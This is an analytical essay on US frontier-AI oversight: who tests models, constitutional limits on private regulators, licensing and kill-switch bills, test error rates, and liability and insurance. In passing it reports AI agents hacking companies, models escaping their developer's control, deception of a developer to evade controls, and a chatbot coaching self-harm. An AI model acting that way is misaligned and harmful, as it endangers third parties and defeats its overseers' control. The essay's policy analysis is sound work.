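The dispute did not involve a failed test, but if the same officials had also controlled the release tests, Anthropic could not have known whether a bad result reflected the model or the dispute. Nor could the public have known whether a company on better terms with the Pentagon had received an easier test. A tester should therefore not report to a department that buys the models. It should publish its criteria before applying them and give its reasons in writing, and developers should be able to appeal to a court. The two rulings suggest that courts offer uneven protection once the government cites national security, so separating the tester from buyers is the most important of these safeguards.

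Appointments are a harder problem. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Such a decision can be reasonable, since a former employee may favour an old employer. But officials can also use it to exclude people from a company they dislike, and the field has few experts. A fixed waiting period for former staff of every developer would make it easier to tell the two motives apart.

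American law now makes it difficult to shield an agency from the president. Thomas argues in Lawfare that without truly independent agencies, a supervisor's attitude will change with the party in power, no matter where Congress places the supervisor. The Federation of American Scientists blames this difficulty on recent Supreme Court decisions about the president's power to dismiss the heads of such agencies, including *Slaughter*. It concludes that private testers under federal oversight have become more attractive. The president has less control over private testers, but the Constitution limits the power they can hold.

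### The constitutional objection to private regulators

Congress may let private bodies help regulate an industry if public officials keep the final authority. The leading recent case is *Alpine Securities v. FINRA*. FINRA tried to expel Alpine, a brokerage, through an expedited procedure. In a preliminary 2024 ruling, the federal appeals court in Washington concluded that FINRA probably could not do so before the SEC reviewed the merits, because expulsion could put a firm out of business. FINRA changed its rules, and in April 2026 a district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge, according to the Washington Examiner.

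An AI body that could block a release would hold comparable power over a product worth billions of dollars. The Cato Institute argues that a lightly supervised private body would exercise public power without enough accountability, while close supervision would add the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. Close supervision would fix the legal defect, but it would also remove much of the speed that justified using a private body.

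One reply is to have experts do the technical work and leave binding decisions to the government. Joseph Hoefer, AI chief at a lobbying firm, writes in the Washington Examiner that Congress should "delegate expertise, not sovereignty". The private body would design and run tests, investigate failures and recommend action, and a federal agency would approve binding rules and review serious sanctions before they took effect. The Cato Institute makes a similar distinction. Experts could continuously revise technical standards and handle minor faults through provisional certificates, and only decisions such as blocking a model would need the full procedure. Congress could set deadlines for the agency's review, decide whether a developer may release the model with interim safeguards during an appeal, and send appeals to one designated court.

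This reply answers most of the objection, because testers need to change their methods often but should rarely need to block a model. Some delay would remain wherever a test itself had legal force. The agency could reduce that delay by setting the acceptable level of danger in its binding rule and treating each test as evidence, so that it could adopt a better test without writing a new rule.

The Cato Institute would go further and divide the work among several private bodies. A body testing for cyber risks might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and one testing for biological risks to the health department, with CAISI setting the thresholds and a minimum standard. Each supervisor would know its subject, and the government could compare the testers' performance. But all the testers would need secure access to the same few models and compete for the same scarce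 specialists. The institute itself warns that developers might look for the most lenient tester.

Closer supervision would not answer a second constitutional argument. In *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, Morgan (2026) argues that FINRA violates the Appointments Clause, which governs how people who exercise executive power get their positions. The president must nominate senior officers and the Senate must confirm them. Congress may allow simpler appointments only for inferior officers. FINRA's staff examine firms, enforce securities law and write rules without any such appointment. Morgan's employer, the Washington Legal Foundation, has made this argument in a court brief in another case, *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If the courts accept it, FINRA and any close copy for AI would be unlawful.

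That would be a large step, and the April ruling on Alpine's challenge to FINRA reached the opposite conclusion. Even if Morgan is right, the argument applies to a private body that enforces the law. It is much weaker against one that only tests models and reports to properly appointed officials, who then decide.

Hoefer thinks the constitutional question becomes serious when participation is compulsory, so a voluntary body could develop its tests before Congress has to settle that question. He would limit any compulsory scheme to five years, after which Congress would have to vote again. The expiry date would put pressure on a captured body, but it would also give developers a deadline for lobbying against a strict body.

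## Deciding what follows from a failed test

When testers find a model dangerous, the response can range from a public warning to an order to shut the model down. As of early December 2026, American law provides for the mild responses but almost none of the strong ones, although the government has improvised one strong response. Three bills in Congress would let officials block a model. How readily officials should do so depends on how often the test is wrong. When a danger is rare, most of the models a test flags may be safe.

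### Publishing, asking and requiring

The mildest response is to publish the result. UK AISI and CAISI did this with Kimi K3 in July, and Moonshot released the weights anyway. Publication still warns defenders and customers, and it gives legislators information they can use. U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill for a federal testing programme, lists informing legislators among its purposes.

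The state laws also rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for such reports, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. From 2028 it will also be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

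None of the three requires a developer to get approval before a release. But SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own published plan, so a company that had promised to hold back a model after a certain test result would break the law by releasing it. This is a weak constraint because the company writes the promise itself and the penalties are small. IAPP's *A view from DC* puts the caps in the state laws at $1 million to $3 million. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would have allowed up to $1 million per violation per day, so a violation lasting a month could have cost $30 million.

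A government can also ask the developer to wait. President Trump's order of 2 June, which provides for a voluntary 30-day review, allows little more. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls section 3(c) critical because it rules out reading the order as authorizing any compulsory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". If a review goes badly, the order gives officials no power to stop the release.

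Officials finished the framework for these reviews by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Semafor reported that the White House planned to brief companies privately, and that firms that were not briefed might have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not seen.

A request carries more weight when the government has just shown what else it can do, as it had when OpenAI agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6. Developers sometimes delay a model without being asked. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns, Rugaber and colleagues reported. The bad result had a consequence in that case, but nobody outside the company could have insisted on it.

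A stronger response to a failed test is to require the company to fix the fault. The accord of 29 September between President Trump and six companies resembles such a requirement, since it calls for internal controls and for outside auditors to check that they work. But auditors report serious faults to the company's own board, and the company faces no legal penalty under the accord for ignoring them. In December the companies accepted dates for these steps. By 31 December each is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have had an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

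The one-page text leaves room for disagreement about what it settles. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start", while David Sacks, who did not sign it, presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text says that turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

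Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a general-purpose model itself, call on the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and restrict the model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. A developer that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, about 200 times the highest American state cap. However, these powers apply to models on the EU market, so the Commission will usually use them after release, which is too late for an open-weight model.

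### Courts, licences and halts

In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would let the Commerce Department block a model only by going to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend one. The department would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Independent evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the department about an imminent risk.

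Safety advocates reacted angrily. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. The court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Anthropic says it will rewrite its wording on state laws, which it has conceded was "not precise enough".

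Anthropic has reason to want a judge involved, given how the Commerce Department and the Pentagon have treated it this year. But a full hearing before any halt is too slow if a model is already attacking other people's computers. A short emergency order followed by prompt court review would protect developers from a vindictive official nearly as well, and would keep the model switched off during the review.

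Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he announced on 3 December, would create a licensing system for advanced models, requiring developers to get approval before release. The developer would have to show that its model is acceptable, whereas Anthropic's draft puts the burden on the government to show that a model is dangerous. This difference matters most when evidence is limited, as it often is after a few weeks of testing.

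The strongest response to a failed test is to order a halt, even for a model already in use. After OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, members of the House proposed a "kill switch" bill that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). Senator John Kennedy planned to introduce a similar bill in September, when Congress had no timetable for voting on it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*).

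The government had already achieved something close to a halt without such a law in June, when its export controls led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export controls are poorly suited to this purpose because they govern who may receive a technology, so they set no safety test that Anthropic could pass to get its models back.

### The bills in Congress

Support for licensing has fallen and then recovered. A few years ago OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models, but American and foreign lawmakers later settled on published safety plans, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. The Great American AI Act followed that trend. It relied on independent verification rather than government approval before deployment, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*.

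The draft would also have suspended state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but thought this suspension made it harmful on balance.

Seven weeks after that draft appeared, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the independent verification organisations that judge developers. Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) gave the Under Secretary 180 days to write each of three sets of rules, including one for licensing the verifiers. It also required an incident to be reported if a model deceived its own developer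 to get round controls, provided this happened outside a designed test and showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) loosely defined "imminent catastrophic risk" as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", which leaves officials and judges to decide how near a danger has to be.

By early December Trahan had revised FRONTIER, and Obernolte was no longer formally on the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with MONITOR and with the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, although the July version of FRONTIER would have.

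| Arrangement | Who tests | Who can block a model | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody | Framework finished by 1 August 2026 |
| September accord | An auditor hired by the company | Only the company | First steps due 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | The developer | Nobody before release | In force since January 2026 |
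| New York RAISE Act | The developer | Nobody before release | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, with an independent audit | Nobody before release | Start of 2027, audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | The developer and, if it chooses, the Commission | The Commission, on the EU market | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department | A federal court | Not introduced |
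| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verification organisations | The federal government | Bill; July version allowed 180 days for the main rules |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The federal regulator, by withholding approval | Bill, announced 3 December 2026 |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Draft; emergency halts almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |

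The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and public deployment, and models would have to meet government standards. CAISI could limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities and require specified levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Violations would bring civil penalties (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards, so developers would find it harder to know in advance which test results would lead to a block.

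The main problem with the SAFE AI Act is its 18-month wait. UK AISI estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, it would grow about 14-fold during the wait (2^(18/4.7) ≈ 14). Officials could use the emergency power in the meantime, but most of the testing system would not yet exist. Congress could shorten the wait by starting with the tests that CAISI already runs and adding the harder standards later.

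### When the test is wrong

Suppose that 2% of frontier models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Nobody knows the real figures, but these are not unreasonable for a young science. Out of 1,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Safe | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

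The chance that a flagged model really is dangerous is therefore

16 / (16 + 49) ≈ 25%.

Three in four flags are false alarms, even though the test correctly passes 95% of safe models, because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. A pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 2% to about 0.4% (4 in 935).

With 20 frontier releases a year, the test would produce about one false alarm a year and catch a dangerous model about once every three years. The regulator would regularly hear from companies it had delayed needlessly, and could seldom point to a disaster it had prevented. If developers responded to the test by building safer models, so that only 0.5% were dangerous, the share of correct flags would fall to about 7%, and the regulator's record would look worse because the policy had succeeded.

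The remedy is to test flagged models again before doing anything drastic. If the second test has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first test's, it will flag about 13 of the 16 dangerous models and only two or three of the 49 safe ones. A model flagged twice then has about an 84% chance of being dangerous. But about three of the dangerous models would pass the second test, and if both tests share a flaw, the second will be much less informative than calculated here.

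These figures also show a difficulty with relying on courts. In an ordinary civil case, the side bringing a claim must show that it is more likely true than not. By that standard, the government would lose after a single flag, which has only a 25% chance of being right, but would probably win after a second. If legislators want a short delay after the first flag, the law has to allow it on weaker evidence than it requires for a ban.

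### Setting the strictness of the gate

How much evidence should justify a delay depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let D be the cost of holding back a safe model and H the harm avoided by holding back a dangerous one. In the example, holding back every flagged model is worthwhile if

16 × H > 49 × D, or H > about 3 × D.

Suppose a month's delay costs $500 million in lost sales and lost benefits to users (D), and holding back a dangerous model prevents $10 billion in damage (H). H is then 20 times D, so the regulator should hold back flagged models and release those that pass. Holding back models that pass would make sense only if H were more than about 230 times D.

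The same method can be used to decide whether to make the test stricter. Suppose a stricter version catches 95% of dangerous models but flags 20% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would catch three more dangerous ones and hold back 147 more safe ones, so it is worth using only if H is more than 49 times D. If H is $10 billion, it is only 20 times D, and the stricter test isn't worth using. If the danger were an engineered pathogen that could do $1 trillion in damage, H would be 2,000 times D, and the stricter test would clearly be worth the extra false alarms. Even a model that passed the original test would then be too risky to release without further checks. A regulator therefore needs different cut-offs for different dangers rather than a single pass mark for "safety".

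The value of H also depends on what happens during the delay. If the month gives only a 10% chance of fixing the fault or preparing defenders, the expected benefit drops from $10 billion to $1 billion. That is twice the cost of the delay, but the example requires three times the cost. A request only to wait can therefore fail the cost test when a delay with a compulsory repair would pass.

Open-weight models need stricter release rules, because nobody can recall the weights if a test wrongly passes a model. The regulator could let a developer release a closed model to a small group of customers during a second test, but block the release of open weights until the result is known.

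### The case over licensing

The strongest argument for a licence is that it settles what happens when testing is unfinished. Under OpenAI's June blueprint, CAISI would have to test a model but could not block it, and the developer could release it once a deadline passed. The Institute for Security and Technology objects that this requirement is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. If the office is overworked, models go out untested. Under a licence, an overworked office would instead keep safe models off the market. A sensible compromise would let a developer release a closed model after a fixed deadline, provided that the developer could still withdraw it, but make an open-weight model wait for a decision.

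Opponents of licensing answer that delay is expensive however the deadline works. The examples above support them when the danger is modest or the test is poor. But a 30-day review costs the developer less if testers start work during training. Defenders also need not wait for the public release, because the June order provides for trusted partners to get early access to covered models.

Licensing could also shut out new competitors. A size threshold protects small companies, but a start-up that grows large enough to challenge the leaders would then face the full cost of approval for the first time. Charging fees in proportion to revenue would reduce this burden. The present informal system is hardly better for newcomers. Ropes & Gray warn that the choice of trusted partners could give some companies preferential access to the best models, and that developers may not know in advance whether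 a classified threshold covers them. Under a licensing system with published criteria and a right of appeal, a start-up would at least know what it had to do.

President Trump's main objection to restrictions is that the United States could lose its lead over China. He said in September that the race has no "second place", according to Rugaber and colleagues. A release gate affects this race less than he suggests, because the developer can train its next model while testers examine the current one. A 30-day review therefore delays each release by 30 days, but the delay does not grow from one model to the next. That is short compared with the lead of four to seven months in cyber ability that closed models had over the best open-weight ones, most of them Chinese. The objection is stronger against the SAFE AI Act's limits on the growth of capabilities, because those would slow the research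 itself. American developers could lose their lead under such limits unless China accepted similar ones.

Another criticism is that a gate at release does nothing about dangers inside the company, such as the escape of OpenAI's models in July. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations urged Senate leaders to require more examination of models before internal as well as external deployment (ARI 2026). The SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators would address this criticism directly, but they might grow friendly with the people they work beside every day. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the same problem with the inspectors it stations at power plants, and limits how long each can stay at one site. Hashim says Anthropic's draft also has useful provisions on dangers inside the company, namely containment failures and automated AI research.

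Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. If a hospital's software is insecure, blocking one dangerous model leaves the hospital open to the next. This is a good reason to spend money on repairs, and the June order directs federal agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better cyber defences. It is a weaker reason to do without the power to block or delay a release, because repairs take time, which a delay can provide. A short delay tied to the repairs may be enough where they are quick, but the case for refusing a licence is much stronger where no good defence exists, as with some biological threats.

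## Relying on buyers, insurers and courts

Even if no official can block a release, a careless developer may lose customers, lose lawsuits and pay more for insurance. These pressures work best when the injured person is a customer, or when the developer can afford the compensation a court orders. They are much weaker against a harm that falls on strangers and costs more than the developer is worth, such as an epidemic.

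### The case for leaving it to the market

Defenders of the market first argue that a regulator can know very little. Lyons distinguishes risk, where people can estimate the odds, from uncertainty, where they can't even list what might go wrong. He thinks an AI regulator would face uncertainty, since even developers with full access to their own models can't predict when a model will make something up. Customers don't have to predict failures. Thousands of them try a model on their own work, across more uses than any testing office could cover, and the dissatisfied ones can switch.

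Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the general principle "permissionless innovation". According to the institute's *The high price of regulating AI*, he would allow experiments unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and would use targeted laws against specific abuses. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, say this approach would leave the government to enforce existing law and help the industry regulate itself.

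Rules also burden companies, especially small ones. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) cites a study in which 33% fewer new apps than expected entered the European market after the EU's privacy law took effect, and an estimate that puts the cost of complying with California's privacy law at $55 billion. Lyons adds that licensing requirements would force developers to standardise their products, leaving them fewer ways to compete. He recalls the economist Harold Demsetz's quip that utilities have often sought regulation because of "the inconvenience of competition".

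This argument is strong for most uses of AI. If a model gives a bank wrong figures, the bank will notice and complain long before a regulator does. The cost figures are less persuasive for frontier models, because the privacy laws covered a huge number of ordinary businesses, while a frontier rule could cover about a dozen very rich ones. *Radical Optionality* raises a more serious objection, that the gravest risks, such as those to national security, are externalities, which markets handle poorly.

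### What buyers punish

Business customers can get substantial concessions from a developer when they bear a risk themselves. After authors and artists began suing AI companies, businesses worried that copyright owners would sue them too for using what the models produced. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend its business customers against such claims and pay any damages. Google and OpenAI made similar promises within about two months, although no law required them to.

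Customers also count interruptions against a supplier. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. The next day, Lawfare reports, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised that any company could download and run it regardless of borders. A model that nobody can withdraw is more dependable for customers but more dangerous for everyone else, so in this case commercial pressure worked against safety.

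Research on American companies suggests that customers care much less about harm to strangers than about harm to themselves. Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott found in 1993 that when a company was accused of fraud, its market value fell by far more than the likely fines, presumably because customers and investors no longer trusted it. In 2005, with Eric Wehrly, they studied companies that had broken environmental laws. Those companies lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, with little or no sign of a further loss from damaged reputation, so customers apparently kept buying from them.

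A hacking incident might hurt an AI developer's reputation more than pollution hurts a polluter's, since a model that attacks a stranger's network could also damage a customer's. But customers have to learn of the incident first. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their July 2026 incidents themselves, and if customers leave companies that disclose incidents, the next company has a reason to keep quiet.

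Governments are unusual buyers because they answer to people who don't use the product. An agency can require independent tests in its contracts, as long as it has someone competent to read the results. The requirement directly affects only developers that want government work, but its effects could spread because training a separate model for one customer is expensive. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that purchasing power can also discourage caution, since the company got into trouble for asking for limits on how the government used its models. Londoño counts the supply-chain designation among the tools the administration could use to retaliate against any AI company.

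### What a lawsuit can reach

A court can protect people who never bought anything from the developer. Most American claims for accidental injury rest on negligence, so the injured person must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm no matter how careful it was.

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence is a better basis for AI liability than strict liability. His main reason is that models benefit many people who pay the developer nothing. If a developer had to pay whenever someone used its advice on medicine doses for self-harm, it would make its model refuse questions that most people ask for good reasons. Under a negligence rule, liability would depend on whether giving the advice was justified.

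The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risks, prefers strict liability for the worst cases. Its model bill, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), compares frontier AI with blasting and other activities that the law treats as abnormally dangerous. The institute has also drafted a bill that would treat frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers. Ramakrishnan replies that product liability would miss a model that escapes during internal use, whereas negligence would cover it. He also finds it hard to say which abilities are abnormally dangerous, since finding software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers.

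Negligence is hard to prove, however. The developer holds the evidence, and many of the experts who could explain it to a jury used to work for a developer or depend on one for access. Ramakrishnan would therefore let a jury infer negligence when a model has plainly malfunctioned, for instance by encouraging a user to commit suicide or by doing something that would be a crime if a person did it. This seems fair, because the developer is best placed to show that it took care.

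Some losses fall outside the law of negligence. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model repeatedly enters a company's online database without destroying anything, but the company spends a lot of money to understand the threat and protect itself. As he reads current law, the company could not recover that money from the developer in tort. In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) identifies several more gaps, although he wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance. Liability would rarely cover election interference or misinformation, because the harm is hard to trace to one developer. A judgment against a foreign developer may be worthless if the developer has no assets in the victim's country. Officials who use AI respond more to political pressure than to the threat of damages.

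Liability can also discourage developers from looking for dangers, because a record of what they find may later help someone sue them. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying for AI, where the public relies on developers to discover most of the risks. Legislatures could add extra damages when a developer failed to investigate or disclose a harm. They could also make directors personally liable after a catastrophe if the company had not employed independent evaluators. Although Ramakrishnan defends negligence law, he doubts that such changes would be enough, and concludes that independent parties need legal power to check developers' work before harm occurs.

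### Damage greater than the company's worth

Suppose a developer is worth $500 billion, and its models have a 0.1% chance each year of causing $5 trillion in damage. The expected harm to the public is

0.1% × $5 trillion = $5 billion a year.

But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is

0.1% × $500 billion = $0.5 billion a year.

A precaution that halved the risk would be worth $2.5 billion a year to the public but only $250 million to the company. If the precaution cost $1 billion, the company would not pay for it if it considered only its own finances. It would also gain nothing from a precaution that limited the damage to $1 trillion, because it would go bankrupt either way.

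The threat of a lawsuit deters a developer less when the damages could exceed what it can pay. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. The problem is smaller for a developer that is part of a much richer company, such as Google, if victims can collect damages from the parent company.

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence handles the problem better than strict liability, because a company that takes reasonable care can hope to owe nothing, which gives it a reason to take care. In his example, a developer worth $5 billion could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion. The first three columns below follow his figures, and the last two add the cost of the precautions to the expected loss under strict liability.

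| Precautions | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total for the developer | Total for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $0.4 billion |

Under strict liability, the developer would choose the basic precautions, although the comprehensive ones would be best for society as a whole. Negligence would help if a court accepted the advanced precautions as reasonable care, because the developer could then spend $50 million and owe nothing, which is cheaper than the basic option at $60 million. But if the court required the comprehensive precautions, the developer would have to spend $200 million to escape liability, and the basic option would again be cheaper. Even a court that judged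 perfectly therefore could not get this developer to take the comprehensive precautions.

### Insurance and pooled cover

One remedy is to make developers buy insurance. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, from the Berkman Klein Center, summarises Weil's framework, which would require more cover as a model's potentially dangerous capabilities grow. The developer pays for the risk through premiums before anything goes wrong, and the insurer can demand precautions, as a fire insurer may insist on sprinklers.

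In the example of the $500 billion developer, an insurer that covered a further $500 billion would have to charge at least $0.5 billion a year. The developer would then bear $1 billion of the $5 billion expected harm instead of $0.5 billion. Full coverage would take $4.5 trillion in insurance, but the whole American property and casualty insurance industry had only about $1 trillion in capital in 2024. The insurer would also need a basis for the 0.1% figure. With no history of such claims, it would have to rely on tests of the model, so it would need the same independent testers as a regulator.

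So far, many insurers are moving away from AI risks. Ordinary liability policies may already cover these risks because nobody thought to exclude them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, issued three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, but that nobody yet knew how many would adopt them. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and cover professional errors.

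An exclusion puts some pressure on businesses that use AI, since they must bear the loss themselves or ask the developer to. But it gives them little reason to choose a safer model. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes the standard definition, which includes any machine-learning system that can create content, so businesses lose their cover however careful the developer is. Insurance would reward care only if premiums varied with the quality of the model.

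Some insurers sell cover for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering policies underwritten at Lloyd's of London that cover losses when an AI tool performs worse than expected. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Insurance Journal that other insurers may decide to charge an extra premium instead of excluding AI. Munich Re's and Armilla's policies are useful, but they cover ordinary business losses, which buyers already have a reason to avoid.

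Weil proposes another remedy for damage too large to insure, namely punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, observes that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation. He would therefore charge developers earlier, when a smaller accident shows that a catastrophe was possible. In the example, the developer escapes $4.5 billion of the expected harm each year. If near misses had a 10% chance of happening each year, the punitive damages would need to be

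$4.5 billion / 0.10 = $45 billion

for each one, which the company could pay. If the chance were only 0.5%, the figure would be $900 billion, and the company would again be unable to pay. The method therefore works only for dangers that give frequent enough warnings, as Weil acknowledges.

It also gives developers a reason to prevent the warnings without reducing the danger behind them. Weil agreed with this objection in the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He proposes setting damages according to how far precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger one, which a court would find very hard to measure. The Constitution also limits the size of punitive awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful, so a near miss that cost its victims $100 million would normally support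 less than $1 billion, far below $45 billion.

The American nuclear industry uses a third remedy, pooled insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as later amended, the operator of a large reactor must buy about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator pays a share, up to about $166 million per reactor. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The law caps the industry's liability at that level, and Congress would decide how to handle any further damage.

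Unlike ordinary insurance, pooling gives each company a reason to care about its competitors' safety. It would still cover only a small part of the damage from an AI catastrophe. If a dozen developers each promised $20 billion, the pool would total $240 billion, less than 5% of the damage in the example. A cap on liability would make the judgment-proof problem worse for a rich developer, because it would protect assets that victims could otherwise claim. An AI version should therefore pool coverage without capping liability.

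Other proposals would change who can sue developers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead proposes shielding certified developers from some suits. This would replace some of the pressure from courts with checks made in advance, so it is worthwhile only if those checks are strict.

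### Lawsuits and investigations in 2026

AI-related lawsuits in the United States rose almost elevenfold between 2021 and 2025, according to a study by the insurance broker Gallagher cited in Insurance Journal. Most have concerned intellectual property, privacy, discrimination, consumer protection or statements to investors. Such cases usually involve an identifiable victim whose loss a court can measure.

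State governments have concentrated on harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. According to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the state wants a court to stop the company from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe and to declare its sale in Florida a public nuisance. On 12 June OpenAI received a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to Harvey's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (2026). On 14 October eight more states sued, alleging that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages delusions and has coached people to kill themselves or others.

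The eight states also complain about AI agents that hacked other companies. They sued under consumer-protection law, which is mainly about deceiving buyers, and they connect the hacks to it by accusing OpenAI of misleading people into thinking that ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing (Associated Press, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026). This approach lets a state act over a danger to people who aren't customers without waiting for them to sue. But it depends on what the company has said, so a developer that promises little about safety has less to fear. OpenAI says that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT, and that a review of its models has found nothing close to the July hack.

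These suits may already be having some effect. OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, after Florida's suit and the subpoena, although it may have planned this anyway. The watchdog group Common Sense Media found in October that some of the new protections don't work as intended. States can win large settlements, but these can take years. In August Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram, nearly three years after dozens of states sued.

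The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, can gather evidence before it sues. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reported that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives on 26 October, the day the company was presenting its planned share sale to investors. An investigation like this can uncover information that customers and insurers have no power to demand, and the timing may have made it more damaging to Anthropic than a fine would be.

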